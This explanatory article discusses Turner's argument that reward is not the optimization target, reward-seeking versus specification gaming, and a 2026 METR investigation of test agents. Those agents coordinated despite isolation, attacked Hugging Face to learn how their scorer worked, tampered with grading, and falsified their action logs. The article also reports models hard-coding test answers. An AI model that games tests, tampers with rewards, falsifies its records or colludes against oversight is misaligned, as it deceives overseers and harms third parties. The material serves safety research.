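*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout), disputes the premise that training on reward produces an agent whose goal is reward. The essay mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which change a network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. The reward affects the network after the action is chosen and need not have been the reason for the choice. When a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, which may be recognising rubbish and moving towards bins. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if they contributed to the action.

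A planner with an accurate model of the scorer can calculate that the three-step plan is worth 72.9 without ever having tried it, but a policy-gradient learner has to carry out the plan before the reward can strengthen it. If the learner randomly tries the necessary action once in a thousand steps, it will do so three times in a row only about once in a billion attempts. The guarantee for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action, but Turner points out that no sensible agent in the real world would do this, since some actions would destroy it.

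A common reply is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as clearing rubbish, and that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as such. He also expects an intelligent agent that cares about clearing rubbish to leave the reward button alone, because pressing it would train the agent to care about the button instead. This is close to current-reward-function optimisation, except that the agent's own learned goals replace the designers' function.

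Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, because its formula explicitly maximises reward, but he doubts that trained systems will resemble AIXI. He suggests that the most important factor is probably how much of an agent's computation is spent searching over plans when it acts. His argument and that of Cohen and colleagues can therefore both be right about different agents. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

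In a later essay, Turner withdrew part of the argument. He had assumed that a network would have no concept of reward early in training, so training could not strengthen a desire for it. But language models have been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and may act on it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He would count a system as reward-seeking if it reliably (more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks) chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and tries to influence the reward signal itself.

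### Flawed tests and altered scorers

Turner separates reward-seeking from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. A model asked to write a program might instead store the expected answer to each test. This exploits a flawed test but leaves the scorer and its inputs unchanged. Turner says that frontier models do this often and calls Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the worst offender he has used, though this is his impression, not a measured rate.

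There is much less evidence that models alter the reward itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, researchers at Anthropic tried to lead a version of Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. According to Turner, the model did so in far fewer than 1% of trials. He thinks this supports his prediction, but adds that no experiment has yet tested for reward-seeking without tampering, because different motives can produce identical behaviour.

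In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, put far more effort into their scorer. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI calls highly persistent. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

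Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. Within hours, they found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they set out to learn how it worked and how to mislead it. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to gather information about the scorer, not to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes the attack as an offshoot of the efforts to trick the scorer.

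As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built the check the agents feared into the scorer, so the answers they already had would have passed. In an MDP, the agent knows its reward function or can learn it from repeated rewards. These agents instead expected a single judgement at the end, by a rule they could not see. The rule was in effect a hidden state, and information about it was valuable to them for the same reason that listening was to the agent in front of the two doors.

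The agents' actions and attempts fall on both sides of Turner's distinction. Handing in a correct answer obtained by an unintended route would have exploited a flawed test. Some agents went further and tried to interfere with the grading process, which is an attempt to tamper with the reward function itself. Others tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which in Everitt and colleagues' terms is tampering with the function's inputs. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests. During the week that METR studied, the agents found no general way to get past the scorer they imagined.

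OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's transcripts came only from those that took part in the communication, so the 7% figure is not a rate for frontier models in general. METR relied heavily on AI models to analyse the transcripts, and warns that it may have missed more sophisticated falsification.

It is also unclear whether these agents were reward-seekers in Turner's sense. An agent with an impossible task never has to choose between completing it and receiving the reward. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which looks odd for an agent that cares only about its own score. But the agents that recruited them often chose ones that were nearly out of time or believed they had already spoiled their chances, and so had little to lose. METR's account of the agents' motives relies largely on their written reasoning. Turner warns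 that such reasoning is ambiguous, because a model that writes about getting a higher reward may want the reward itself, want it for some other purpose or simply mean doing well.
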